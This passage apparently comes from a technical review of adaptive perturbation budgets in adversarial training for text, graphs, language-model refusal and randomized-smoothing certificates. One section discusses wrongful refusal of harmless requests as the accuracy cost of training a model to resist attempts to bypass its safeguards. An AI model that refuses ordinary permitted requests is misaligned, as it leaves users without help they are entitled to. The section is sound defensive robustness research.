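Words are discrete, so adversarial training for text usually perturbs the vectors that represent them. The perturbed vectors may not correspond to any real sentence. If a whole sentence shares one budget, the perturbation can fall mostly on one word. For example, in a sentence of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) with a Euclidean budget of 1, an even spread gives each token 0.25, but the attack can put the full 1 on a single token. *TAVAT* (2020) limits the change to each token separately, which keeps training from distorting one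 word too much. This varies the budget within a sentence rather than between sentences, so it doesn't test whether difficult sentences need smaller budgets.

Graphs have a similar problem. In a citation network, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and the model predicts a paper's field partly from its neighbours. Attackers add or remove links. According to *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a budget of 5% of the links in Cora-ML, a standard citation dataset, allows 798 changes, although most nodes have fewer than three links. If all the changes could fall on a few nodes, those papers might end up among the citations of a different field, and their original labels would be wrong.

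The paper therefore adds a limit for each node. It cites earlier work on artificial graphs, which found that changing more links than a node originally had usually changes its true class. Without such limits, one adversarially trained model learned to ignore the links almost entirely. This is an extreme example of how a uniform budget can reduce accuracy, because the model becomes robust by discarding useful information. Limits based on a node's links come from the data, so they don't shrink when the model is weak.

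Attacks on a node's own features, such as the words in a paper, also affect nodes unequally. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives how the worst perturbation divides a total budget among the nodes. The length of each node's perturbation is proportional to √(k + 1), where k is its number of links, so a node with 15 links gets a perturbation twice as large as a node with 3. A single budget for the whole graph therefore produces unequal perturbations across nodes.

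### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training can help a language model refuse harmful requests despite attempts to bypass its safeguards. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and trains it to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how this training changes a model's representation of refusal.

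For language models, the loss in accuracy is wrongly refusing harmless requests, such as a request for help with killing a computer process. A model that refuses everything would withstand every attack meant to elicit a harmful answer, so a model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little without its refusal rate on harmless ones.

The circularity objection would be especially serious for a per-prompt budget. If the budget shrank whenever an attack succeeded, training would become mildest on the harmful requests that the model is worst at refusing. Per-layer budgets are easier to justify because activations differ in size between layers, so the same ε can be a large change in one layer and a negligible change in another.

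### Certificates when the noise depends on the input

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an input and certifies a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of copies that agree. The noise level σ is usually the same for all inputs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that inputs near the boundary stay correctly classified only under little noise, while distant ones could take more and have a larger certified distance. If 99% of the copies still agree when σ rises from 0.25 to 1, the certified distance grows from 0.58 to 2.33.

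An attacker who changes the input may also change the noise. This is a problem because, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out, the proof compares votes at the original and altered inputs under the same noise distribution. If σ is 1 at the original input and 0.9 at the altered one, the second vote comes from a different classifier, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

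Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that earlier methods with input-dependent noise lacked valid guarantees for this reason. They also prove that σ may change only slowly from one input to the next when inputs have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise has a typical length of about 55σ, with a spread of only about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 5% increases the typical length by 2.8σ, about four times that spread. The two noise distributions then hardly overlap, so a vote under one is weak evidence about a vote under the other.

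*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) describes the benefit of varying σ as "quite limited" once the guarantee is valid. Its method instead combines several smoothed classifiers with different noise levels, which can abstain when their confidence is low. The paper reports that this gives larger certificates and a better accuracy trade-off than the method of Súkeník and colleagues.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level σ can vary between inputs as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region around each input. The choice of σ then needs its own certificate, and the final guarantee extends only as far as both certificates hold. This avoids circularity when a model chooses the σ used to certify it, because an attacker inside the certified region can't change σ.

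### What carries over between domains

In medical classification, tabular data and recommender systems, adaptive budgets improve robustness more reliably than clean accuracy. In the CT and skin experiments, a well-chosen uniform budget is hard to beat on clean accuracy, though a poor choice can perform very badly. The exceptions are AMAT on tiny test sets and SIP-AT, which often reduces robustness. Most of these results rely on PGD or older attacks, so the robustness gains are less certain than the clean accuracy figures.

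The best way to vary a budget depends on what the attacker can change. Malware authors can alter only some parts of a file, and a few changed links can turn a graph node that has only two into what is effectively a different node. These facts let a defender set different budgets for different features or nodes without relying on the model. An attacker can change any pixel in an image, so image methods have to infer the budget from the model or from what people see. In poisoning attacks on recommender systems, the attacker does not directly change the vectors that training perturbs, and even a uniform budget often improves recommendations on clean data.
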